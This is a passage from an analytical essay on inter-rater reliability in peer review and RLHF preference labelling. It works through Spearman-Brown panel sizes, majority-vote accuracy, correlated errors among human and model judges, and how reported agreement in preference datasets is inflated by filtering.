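The two halves are not comparable, though. The first describes a single reviewer's score and the second describes committee averages, which should agree better because averaging removes some of the individual opinion. With three reviewers per committee, the variance of e falls to 1.27 / 3 = 0.42, and the two averages should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42) = 0.75 (or 0.72 with severity left in the scores). The observed correlation was 0.55, which for three-reviewer averages implies a single-rater reliability of 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55), or about 0.29. Lawrence does not make this calculation, which applies the standard formula for averages to the published figures.

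The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 170 papers, a measured correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value between about 0.43 and 0.65. A reliability of 0.29 is also close to the value of about 0.3 that the 2021 experiment implies. *the nips experiment* (2014), a blog post based only on the accept and reject decisions, estimates that scores for the same paper varied between one and four times as much as quality varied between papers, measured in standard deviations. A reliability of 0.29 implies a ratio of about 1.6, which is within that range, while the fitted model's ratio of about one is at the very bottom of it.

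Discussion among reviewers may explain why the model overestimated agreement. The model treats anything the reviewers of one paper have in common as shared quality. If three reviewers read each other's comments and move their scores closer together, the estimate of f goes up, even if a second committee would not have moved its scores the same way. Carnes and Pier found that discussion in their mock grant panels raised agreement within panels but not between them.

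The dates fit this explanation. Lawrence's talk notes, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, list 21 July 2014 as the deadline for reviews and 4 August as the day authors received them. The organisers set aside the two weeks in between for discussion and extra reviews. The post about the model is dated 2 August, so even the earliest fit could have used scores that some reviewers had already revised. If the published variances come from the final scores, those scores followed another two weeks of discussion after the authors replied.

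The gap also indicates roughly how large the effect would have to be. For the averages to correlate at 0.55, about 0.94 of the 1.28 must be quality that both committees saw, and the other 0.34 must be agreement specific to one committee. Two reviewers from different committees would then correlate at 0.94 / 2.55, or about 0.37. That is higher than the 0.29 obtained by assuming that reviewers on the same committee judge independently. Under either assumption, the correlation is well below 0.50. Discussion could produce the agreement within a committee, but an area chair might also pick reviewers with similar outlooks. Scores saved before anyone had seen a colleague's review would show whether discussion was the cause.

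### From scores to choices

A rater who chooses between answers A and B is in effect comparing two scores of their own:

y_A − y_B = (f_A − f_B) + (taste_A − taste_B) + (noise_A − noise_B)

When a reviewer compares two responses, their severity cancels out because it shifts both scores equally, but their taste and the variation in their judgement from one occasion to the next still affect the result. Generalisability theory makes the same distinction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, separates errors that change the order of the items from errors that move all the scores up or down. A comparison removes only the second kind.

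With the fitted NeurIPS variances, the difference between one reviewer's scores for two unrelated papers has a reliability of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for a single score. A perfect correction for severity would give the same small gain. The gain may be smaller for preference data, because two answers to one prompt tend to be more alike than two random papers. If half the variance in quality were common to both answers, the reliability of the difference would fall to 0.34. Some of the rater's taste would also cancel, since someone who dislikes poetry will think less of both poems, and that would push the reliability back up.

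In experiments that collected both kinds of judgement, reviewers agreed more when they compared two items than when they judged one at a time, but the size of the gain varied widely. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked fifteen experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts per painting, both by scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. Agreement between their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.697 for the scores and 0.795 for the choices. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation under several methods. They measured agreement on which translation was better with Krippendorff's alpha. When the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.218 for Chinese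 to English and 0.235 for English to German. When they chose the better of two, it was 0.238 and 0.240.

Zhao and colleagues credit the comparisons with removing differences in how experts use the scale, but differences in severity cannot explain the gain. A harsh expert and a lenient one can rank fifty paintings identically, and the agreement measure uses only the rankings. Song and colleagues also turned each translator's scores into an order before measuring agreement, so severity cannot explain their gain either. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the five-point scale forced ties between paintings that an expert could tell apart. Each expert also compared each painting with about 24 others, which averages out some occasion noise, but the advantage reportedly survived when the number of judgements was equalised. That leaves the coarse scale as a likely cause. Song and colleagues had deliberately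 picked translation systems of similar quality, so their raters had smaller differences to detect.

Asking raters to examine both options closely may improve agreement more than asking them to choose one. When translators in a study by Song and colleagues marked errors in two translations side by side, agreement (alpha) rose to 0.251 and 0.359.

Raters can also have habits specific to pairwise choice. The closest equivalent of severity would be a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first, but *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no such bias among its annotators. If raters also mark the strength of a preference, another form of severity appears, because some will write "much better" where others write "slightly better".

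A rater's severity matters most when raters judge one text at a time, for example when they decide whether a comment is hateful. *Rating the Raters* (2026) accounts for severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which places the hatefulness of each comment and the severity of each rater on one scale. In this model, a comment must be more hateful for a more severe rater to label it hateful. Two raters who differ in severity could therefore rank all the comments in the same order and still label half of them differently.

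### The same rater twice

Researchers rarely ask the same person to judge an item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 language processing papers reported whether annotators agreed with themselves. Very few of the annotation workers interviewed for the same study had measured this self-agreement either.

The most direct evidence on choices between chatbot answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Its participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

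| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants could also call the answers about the same, so some of the 24 changes may involve ties rather than reversals. Because the sample is small, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still thought the slight preferences too unreliable to use, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the strong ones, although strong preferences also failed to repeat about a quarter of the time.

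A self-agreement rate of 68% is low, given that Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. But within one task, if people's slips are independent, two equally consistent raters cannot agree with each other more often than each agrees with themselves, however similar their tastes. If self-agreement is 68%, agreement of 63% between raters would leave little disagreement for differences in taste to explain.

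Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, although those prompts were less alike. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and rated a reworded version 0.

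They then examined 44 large rating changes in PRISM in which the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both reactions are reasonable, so this kind of occasion noise is not simply carelessness, and telling raters to concentrate may not remove it.

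Data in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) suggest that occasion noise accounts for about a quarter of the variance behind disagreement between raters, and that severity and taste account for the rest. In the main experiment, two professional translators who scored the same translation on its own differed by an average of 20.0 points out of 100. When one translator unknowingly scored the same translation twice, the scores differed by 9.7 points. Variance grows with the square of these differences, so the share from occasion noise is about (9.7 / 20.0)², or 24%. Across the six versions of the task, the share ranges from 14% to 55%. These are probably underestimates, because the repeats came within the same batch of work and translators may have remembered some of their scores.

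Annotators appear less consistent over a longer gap. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to score the same documents again two months later. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.40, and at 0.19 under a more detailed method that required classifying every error. Scores from two separate groups of annotators correlated better, at 0.48 and 0.28 respectively. Taken literally, these figures mean that annotators agreed with other people more than with their own earlier scores, which the four-part model does not allow if everyone works equally carefully. Perhaps the annotators took less care over documents they had already scored, or perhaps the groups differed in some other way.

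In other tasks, annotators are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low, with an alpha of 0.33. They had different standards, so asking each of them again would have done almost nothing to increase agreement.

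A reviewer's standards can also change over time. One annotator scored AI-generated images for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) and rescored some of them six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 by weighted kappa. The scores changed mostly because the annotator paid closer attention to errors in how the images represented the community, so averaging the rounds would mix an earlier standard with a later one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related concern that working conditions may push many raters' judgements in the same direction. If all raters become less patient with long answers at the end of a shift, averaging their labels will not remove that bias.

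Developers can look for unstable choices without repeating any question. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three choices are inconsistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting such cycles, but it presents only the theory, with no experiment. Raters cannot pass this check by remembering their earlier answers, but it catches fewer slips than repeating questions does. A rater who has a clear order in mind but slips on one choice in five will contradict themselves on 32% of repeated pairs, but will produce a cycle in only 16% of triples. A rater choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

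### Consistent errors

Lawrence concluded from the 2014 experiment that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If a good paper is wrongly rejected half the time because of the reviewers it happens to draw, submitting it to three conferences with fresh reviewers gives it an 87.5% chance of getting in somewhere. If every reviewer in the field rejects work of that kind, it will fail all three times, and an experiment with two committees will record perfect agreement. *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014) makes a similar point. Its author would have been worried if the committees had never differed, because that would be a sign of groupthink.

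Retests also can't show whether a rater is judging what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can still repeat every choice. They also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness among inconsistent raters. But the scale itself may produce part of the gap, because someone who gives nearly everything 100 can hardly be inconsistent, while someone who answers at random will average about 50.

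A developer who keeps only the raters who pass a retest may select for people who follow simple rules, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would score 100% on it.

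## How reliability grows with the size of the panel

Reviewers' severity, their taste and random noise usually account for more than half of the variation in single reviewers' scores, so journals and funders average the scores of several reviewers. If each of k reviewers makes an independent error with variance V, the sum of their errors has variance kV. The average is that sum divided by k, which divides the variance by k², so the error in the average has variance V/k.

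If single scores have a variance of 1, quality contributes r, the single-rater reliability, and errors contribute 1 − r. Averaging shrinks only the errors, so the panel reliability is

R_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

| Raters per item | r = 0.08 | r = 0.34 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
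| 1 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Raters needed for 0.8 | 46 | 8 | 4 |

The middle column uses Erosheva and colleagues' estimate for the full range of NIH proposals. The left column is closer to what Carnes and Pier found among proposals that had already won funding.

Each extra rater adds less than the one before. At r = 0.34, the second rater raises reliability by 0.17, the fifth by 0.05 and the tenth by less than 0.02. Solving the formula for k gives the panel needed for any target R:

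k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Moving the target from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the panel by 2.25, whatever the value of r.

Erosheva and colleagues use a rule of thumb from Cicchetti, under which reliability below 0.4 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. Chance can still affect results considerably when reliability is excellent. Two separate panels, each with a reliability of 0.8, produce average scores that correlate at 0.8. If scores followed a bell curve and each panel picked the better half of the items, the panels would disagree on about one item in five.

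The formula predicts measured reliability well. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, repeated a well-known task in which people score how similar two words are in meaning. They used Mechanical Turk to collect two new sets of 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, from which the formula predicts 0.946 for averages of 13. The measured reliability of those averages was 0.940. Predictions based on only two ratings per pair also came close, so a developer can use a small sample with two ratings per item to estimate how reliable a larger panel would be.

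Reviews of observing proposals at the European Southern Observatory show a similar pattern. *Peer-review under review* (2018) reports that the top quarters of proposals ranked by two independent referees overlapped by 34%, compared with 25% expected by chance. For two panels of six, the overlap was 55%. If scores follow a bell curve, a 34% overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 between referees. From that, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.62 between panels of six, which corresponds to an overlap of about 55%, matching the reported figure.

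### How many reviewers a grant proposal needs

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analyzed an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal received about 26 reviews, far more than any funder collects. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, they estimate that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 and that 12 would be needed for 0.5. These figures imply a single-rater reliability of about 0.077, so a panel would need 48 reviewers to reach 0.8.

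The NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals, which restricts their range of quality, though half were included in an earlier version that the NIH had turned down. At the full-range reliability of 0.34, two reviewers are enough to reach 0.5. The NIH therefore needs two or twelve reviewers, depending on which proposals they have to tell apart.

Range restriction probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For reliability to fall from 0.34 to 0.077 with equally good reviewers, the variance between proposals would have to shrink by about 84%. Keeping only the true best tenth of all proposals would shrink it by roughly that much, but this sample deliberately included weaker ones. The experiment also replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. Real NIH reviewers often know who the applicant is, and a shared opinion of the applicant may make their scores more alike.

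The number of reviewers needed also depends on the question. Rating a proposal's significance with a reliability of 0.5 takes 17 reviewers if differences in how harshly they score don't matter, and 21 if they do. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, for whom three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may not be a good way to judge a scientist.

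Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, arrived at a much larger number. An NIH working group had recommended four or more reviewers per application. Kaplan and colleagues applied the standard sample-size formula

n = (1.96 × σ / L)²

where σ is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores for one proposal and L is the margin of error allowed at 95% confidence. They had no suitable data on NIH reviewers, so they took σ = 1 from a study in which undergraduates scored ten proposals for short films from 1 to 5. Four reviewers then pin down a proposal's average to within one point, 384 to within 0.1 and 38,416 to within 0.01. They chose 0.01 because the NIH reported averages to two decimal places and sometimes made funding decisions on differences that small.

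The arithmetic is correct. Showing that a proposal scoring 3.56 differs from one scoring 3.57 would take even more reviewers, about twice as many, because both averages are uncertain. But ranking proposals does not usually require this precision. The formula leaves out how much proposals differ from one another, which determines how much error is acceptable in a ranking. If reviewers' scores for one proposal have a standard deviation of 1 and single-rater reliability is 0.34, the proposals' true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. An average of eight reviewers then has a reliability of 0.8, even though its margin of error is also about 0.7 points. Most pairs of proposals are far enough apart for eight reviewers to put them in the right order.

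The pairs whose order remains in doubt are nearly equal. Kaplan and colleagues show that the order of five film proposals kept changing as they added reviewers, and one that ranked poorly at first came out on top after 25 reviewers. The five had final averages between 3.46 and 3.64, so a funder that picked the wrong one would lose at most 0.18 points on a five-point scale. For the applicants, though, the choice determines who gets a grant, and no affordable panel can settle such cases fairly by score. Forscher and colleagues mention a lottery among sound proposals as one alternative.

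*Menage a Quoi?* (Snell, 2015) used simulations to look for the best number of reviewers. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research had nine reviewers independently score each of 100 fellowship applications, chosen at random from a competition of 406. Snell simulated panels of 1 to 21 reviewers by drawing repeatedly from each application's nine scores, then ranked the applications by their simulated averages and recorded which would win. Snell ran 10,000 rounds for each of five success rates, from 5% to 50%, and used Cohen's kappa to measure how often the decision stayed the same when the panel gained one more reviewer. Kappa reached 0.61 or more with four to five reviewers, and adding more improved it only slightly. Snell recommends five reviewers as a practical optimum and considers three or fewer too inconsistent.

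This method makes panels look more consistent than they are, because a simulated panel of six includes all five scores from the panel of five. At r = 0.34, with half the applications succeeding, adding a sixth reviewer to a panel of five would change about 7% of decisions, while replacing all five would change about 24%. Snell's result therefore concerns when another reviewer stops being worth the cost, and two separate panels of five could still disagree on many decisions. The gains on the Spearman-Brown curve also shrink steadily, with no bend at five, so where to stop depends on the price of a review and how serious a wrong decision would be.

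Snell also found that extra reviewers matter much more for some applications than for others. With five reviewers and a success rate of 25%, about 45% of applications had almost no chance of winning, about 5% were almost certain to win, and the outcome for the other half depended on luck.

### Majority votes

The usual way to combine several raters' choices between two answers is a majority vote. Wong and Paritosh know of no formula that gives the reliability of a majority vote from the reliability of single votes. If each pair has a right answer, however, its accuracy is easy to calculate, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose each rater is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

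p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.65 this is 0.275 + 0.444, or about 72%.

| Accuracy of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | 21 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% | 68% |
| 65% | 72% | 76% | 83% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | 99.9% |

Voting helps least where raters find the choice hardest. A majority vote of 21 raters who are each right 55% of the time is only slightly more accurate than a single rater who is right 65% of the time. More accurate raters can therefore greatly reduce the number of votes needed. One rater who is right 80% of the time is as accurate as a majority vote of seven who are each right 65% of the time.

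A second rater does not make the label more accurate. Suppose two raters are each right with probability p. If they agree, the label is their shared choice, and if they disagree, the developer has to toss a coin. Overall, the label is right with probability p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. In the same way, four raters are no more accurate than three. A second rater is still useful for measuring agreement.

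The table assumes that every pair is equally hard, and the benefit of voting depends heavily on this assumption. The 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors could arise if each was right 84% of the time on every pair, in which case a majority of five would be right on about 97% of pairs. It could also arise if 46% of the pairs were obvious and raters guessed on the rest. Accuracy would then stay at 73% however many people voted, because a majority of guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. Collecting five or more votes on a sample of pairs would help distinguish these cases, because guessing produces many close splits, such as 3–2, and few unanimous votes on the hard pairs.

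Adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate on pairs that most raters get wrong. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers may have been mostly wrong on some pairs, since they often preferred answers with broken web links. Suppose every rater is wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and each is right 80% of the time on the others. One rater is then right on 72% of all pairs, a majority of three on 81% and a majority of five on 85%, but no panel can exceed 90%.

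### Errors that raters share

The same limit applies to averages. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item. The error variance of an average of k raters is then

V × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With ρ = 0, this is V/k as before. With any positive ρ, it falls towards ρV and never below it. Dividing V by this expression gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

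effective raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, the equivalent number of independent raters approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, an unlimited number of raters is worth only five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described them as often "remarkably low".

Suppose that true quality makes up 0.34 of the variance in single scores, errors make up the other 0.66, and the correlation between two raters' errors, ρ, is 0.2. The two raters' scores then correlate at 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.47, because both scores reflect the item's quality and some shared error. An analyst who sees only the scores will take 0.47 as the single-rater reliability and put it into the Spearman-Brown formula.

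| Raters per item | Error variance left | Quality's actual share of the variance | Reliability the analyst calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.13 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With 20 raters, nearly a third of the average's variance is still error, although the analyst thinks the average is almost free of error. The formula correctly predicts how well another 20 raters of the same kind would reproduce the result, but they would reproduce the shared mistakes too.

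Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a much more extreme case in SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news article summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Single crowdworkers had a reliability of 0.48 to 0.50, depending on the quality they were rating. For the average of all five, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an excellent reliability of about 0.83. But the crowdworkers' averages barely correlated with the experts' averages, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07.

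The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, but hardly at all on which of 16 systems had written it. They would be useless for deciding which system is best, even with more crowdworkers of the same kind. Narayanan doesn't establish why the crowdworkers and experts differed, or that the experts were right. In their second round of rating, the experts could see one another's earlier scores, which may have inflated their agreement.

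The best measurements of how errors overlap come from AI models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

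The result was similar when the models chose between two answers to a prompt. Nine models were worth 2.0 independent votes, and their majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single model was right on 95.5%. A panel can still be useful, particularly if nobody knows in advance which member is best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 model judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

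People appear to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels for the same items are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison can't detect mistakes that most people make, because the majority vote of the same 100 people defined the right answer. The estimate also treats the people as interchangeable and their labels as independent once the item is fixed. Raters who work for one company, follow the same instructions and passed the same screening test may well share more errors.

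If human raters tend to make the same mistakes, recruiting people who make different ones can improve reliability more than enlarging the panel. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found among models, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. If the correlation were 0.20, nine judges would be equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

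## How many people label preference data and how far they agree

Preference datasets have been labelled by as few as three people and as many as about a thousand. In the early datasets, most pairs had one rater. Newer datasets often have three to five raters per pair, but their creators tend to discard judgements that don't match the others, so the agreement they report can be far higher than two independent raters would reach.

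### From one rater per pair to five

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI had contractors from the data-labeling company Scale AI pick the best of four texts. For its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it used labelers from Scale, Upwork and Lionbridge to compare summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. It usually had only one labeler judge each pair of summaries, because it wanted as many labels as possible. But 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so that the team could compare labelers. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

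The team also tested panels of three labelers on pairs that enough labelers had judged. The panel's most common choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. If labelers and researchers were each right on 83% of pairs and made independent errors, the panel would be expected to match 78% of the time. Voting would not have helped if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone guessed, so at least some of it came from errors that adding two labelers could correct.

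Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers made each one during a live conversation by choosing which answer to continue with, so only one person judged it. The researchers selected workers for the quality of their conversations, without checking whether they agreed. When the researchers later judged about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers 63% of the time. They suspect that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

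Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023). In separate tests of the finished models, three annotators rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on AC2, a version of the AC1 coefficient that gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

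NVIDIA used many more annotators, about 1,000 for *HelpSteer2* (2024). They scored answers on qualities such as helpfulness, with up to five annotators per answer. They also chose between the two answers to each prompt, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released those choices. A larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 pairs, 54% of them from specialists in science, code or particular languages. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair.

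Other recent datasets are much smaller. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos, sounds and 3D objects, and three PhD students from the research team labelled all of them. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to questions they themselves had once asked. Nobody else could have judged in their place, so only retesting the same participants can show how reliable those labels are.

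| Source | Pairs | Rater pool | Raters per pair | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | about 64,000 | – | usually 1 | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues | about 162,000 | about 20 people gave 80% of the data | 1 | 63%, with researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 200,000 to 1.2 million | about 40 | – | 73% |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | – | 3 in tests | AC2 0.37–0.55 in tests |
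| MultiPref | – | – | 4 | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness scores | 10,681 | about 1,000 | up to 5, 3 kept | weighted kappa 0.47, then 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,118 | about 1,000 | 3–5, 3 kept | weighted kappa 0.49, then 0.88 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 40,476 | – | – | weighted kappa 0.89 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3,725 | 3 | 3 | alpha 0.70 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 | – | 3 | alpha 0.59 |
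| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 821 | 87 | 1 | retest only |

Papers can differ even on the number of pairs in a dataset. For OpenAI's summaries, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports 64,000 pairs, while *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons under the same dataset name.

Leading developers were once fairly open about their raters. OpenAI's 2020 paper includes a survey of 21 labelers, 45% of them American and 30% Filipino. According to Shen and colleagues, by 2024 technical reports for the best models stressed the quality of preference data but gave "little to no details" about it. The later rows of the table come from datasets released for research and may not describe the raters behind today's commercial models. To judge a developer's labels, an outsider would need to know the number of raters per pair, the size of the pool, and the agreement on a sample before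 any cleaning. They would also need to know the busiest raters' share of the work, because a pool of hundreds is effectively much smaller if 20 of them supply most of the labels.

### Why the agreement figures can't be compared directly

The treatment of ties alone can change measured agreement by more than ten percentage points. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. On 70 pairs both have a preference, and they agree on 56 of these. On 20 pairs only one rater sees a tie, and on 10 both do. Excluding every pair with a tie gives 80% agreement (56 of 70). Counting ties as a third verdict gives 66%. If the raters must choose and they guess whenever they see a tie, agreement is about 71%.

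OpenAI's summary team excluded ties when it compared labelers with researchers. Jin and colleagues allowed ties, while Meta and NVIDIA made annotators choose. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, and they have some evidence that this worked. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases.

The number of options also affects how to interpret an agreement rate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, where guessing gives 25%. Their kappa was (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. Raters choosing between two texts would need 73% agreement for the same kappa.

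Agreement also depends on whose labels are compared. On one set of summaries, OpenAI's labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, much as discussion raised agreement within the mock NIH panels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports about 70% consistency between human annotators and domain experts. Anthropic's 63% agreement was also between two groups, so it could reflect different standards as well as careless work.

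Training can close such a gap. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, researchers and annotators at first disagreed over what counted as harmless on topics such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. The researchers changed the criteria and discussed questions with the labelling firm almost daily. Over two months, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers accepted only batches that reached 90%. This agreement shows that the annotators had learned the researchers' rules, and a team with different rules might have reached 90% on different labels.

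Narrower questions also produce more agreement. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed on 69.0% of pairs when they judged helpfulness alone, 66.5% when they judged safety alone, and 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. An answer can be more helpful but less safe than its rival, so raters giving an overall preference must each decide which matters more.

### Agreement after the disagreements have gone

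Discarding contested judgements raises measured agreement the most, though it doesn't make the annotators more reliable. Wang and colleagues asked three to five annotators to rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The raw judgements had a weighted kappa of 0.489. They then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Another 22% of pairs had an average close to zero, and without them kappa was 0.878.

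This selection can produce perfect agreement even from random votes. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always make the same choice, so a developer who keeps the three most similar votes will measure 100% agreement among people who never read the answers. On a graded scale, some disagreement remains, but the selection still raises measured agreement. The kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is very close to the filtered value for its predecessor, so similar filtering could explain it.

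Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their distance. On the scale from −3 to 3, ratings of −3 and −1 receive the same penalty as ratings of −1 and 1, because both pairs are two points apart, but only in the second pair do the raters prefer different answers. *Diverging Preferences* also gives a lower weighted kappa for the HelpSteer2 preferences, 0.389, so even the unfiltered figure is uncertain.

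Filtering is useful if the aim is a clean training set, and it may remove real mistakes. But agreement measured after filtering describes only the pairs that were kept, so it can't be used to work out how many raters a new pair needs. The 0.489 is a better starting point for that.

Omni-Reward reports an alpha of 0.701. Jin and colleagues first removed 23% of their samples because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific, then another 15% because the three annotators reached no consensus. They give the alpha immediately after describing the second cut, but don't say whether they computed it before or after that cut.

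The alpha of 0.701 was probably calculated after the second cut. The first cut removed 23% of the original samples and the second removed 15%, so the second removed about a fifth of the labelled pairs. This estimate assumes that the annotators gave three different verdicts (first answer, second answer and tie) on each of those pairs, and that 20% of verdicts on the other pairs were ties, with the rest split evenly between the two answers. Under these assumptions, alpha could have been 0.701 before the cut only if the annotators agreed unanimously on every other pair. If it was 0.701 after the cut, alpha for all the labelled pairs was about 0.46, which is close to the raw agreement in the NVIDIA data and somewhat below the 0.59 in the dementia-care study.

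### Agreement on close pairs

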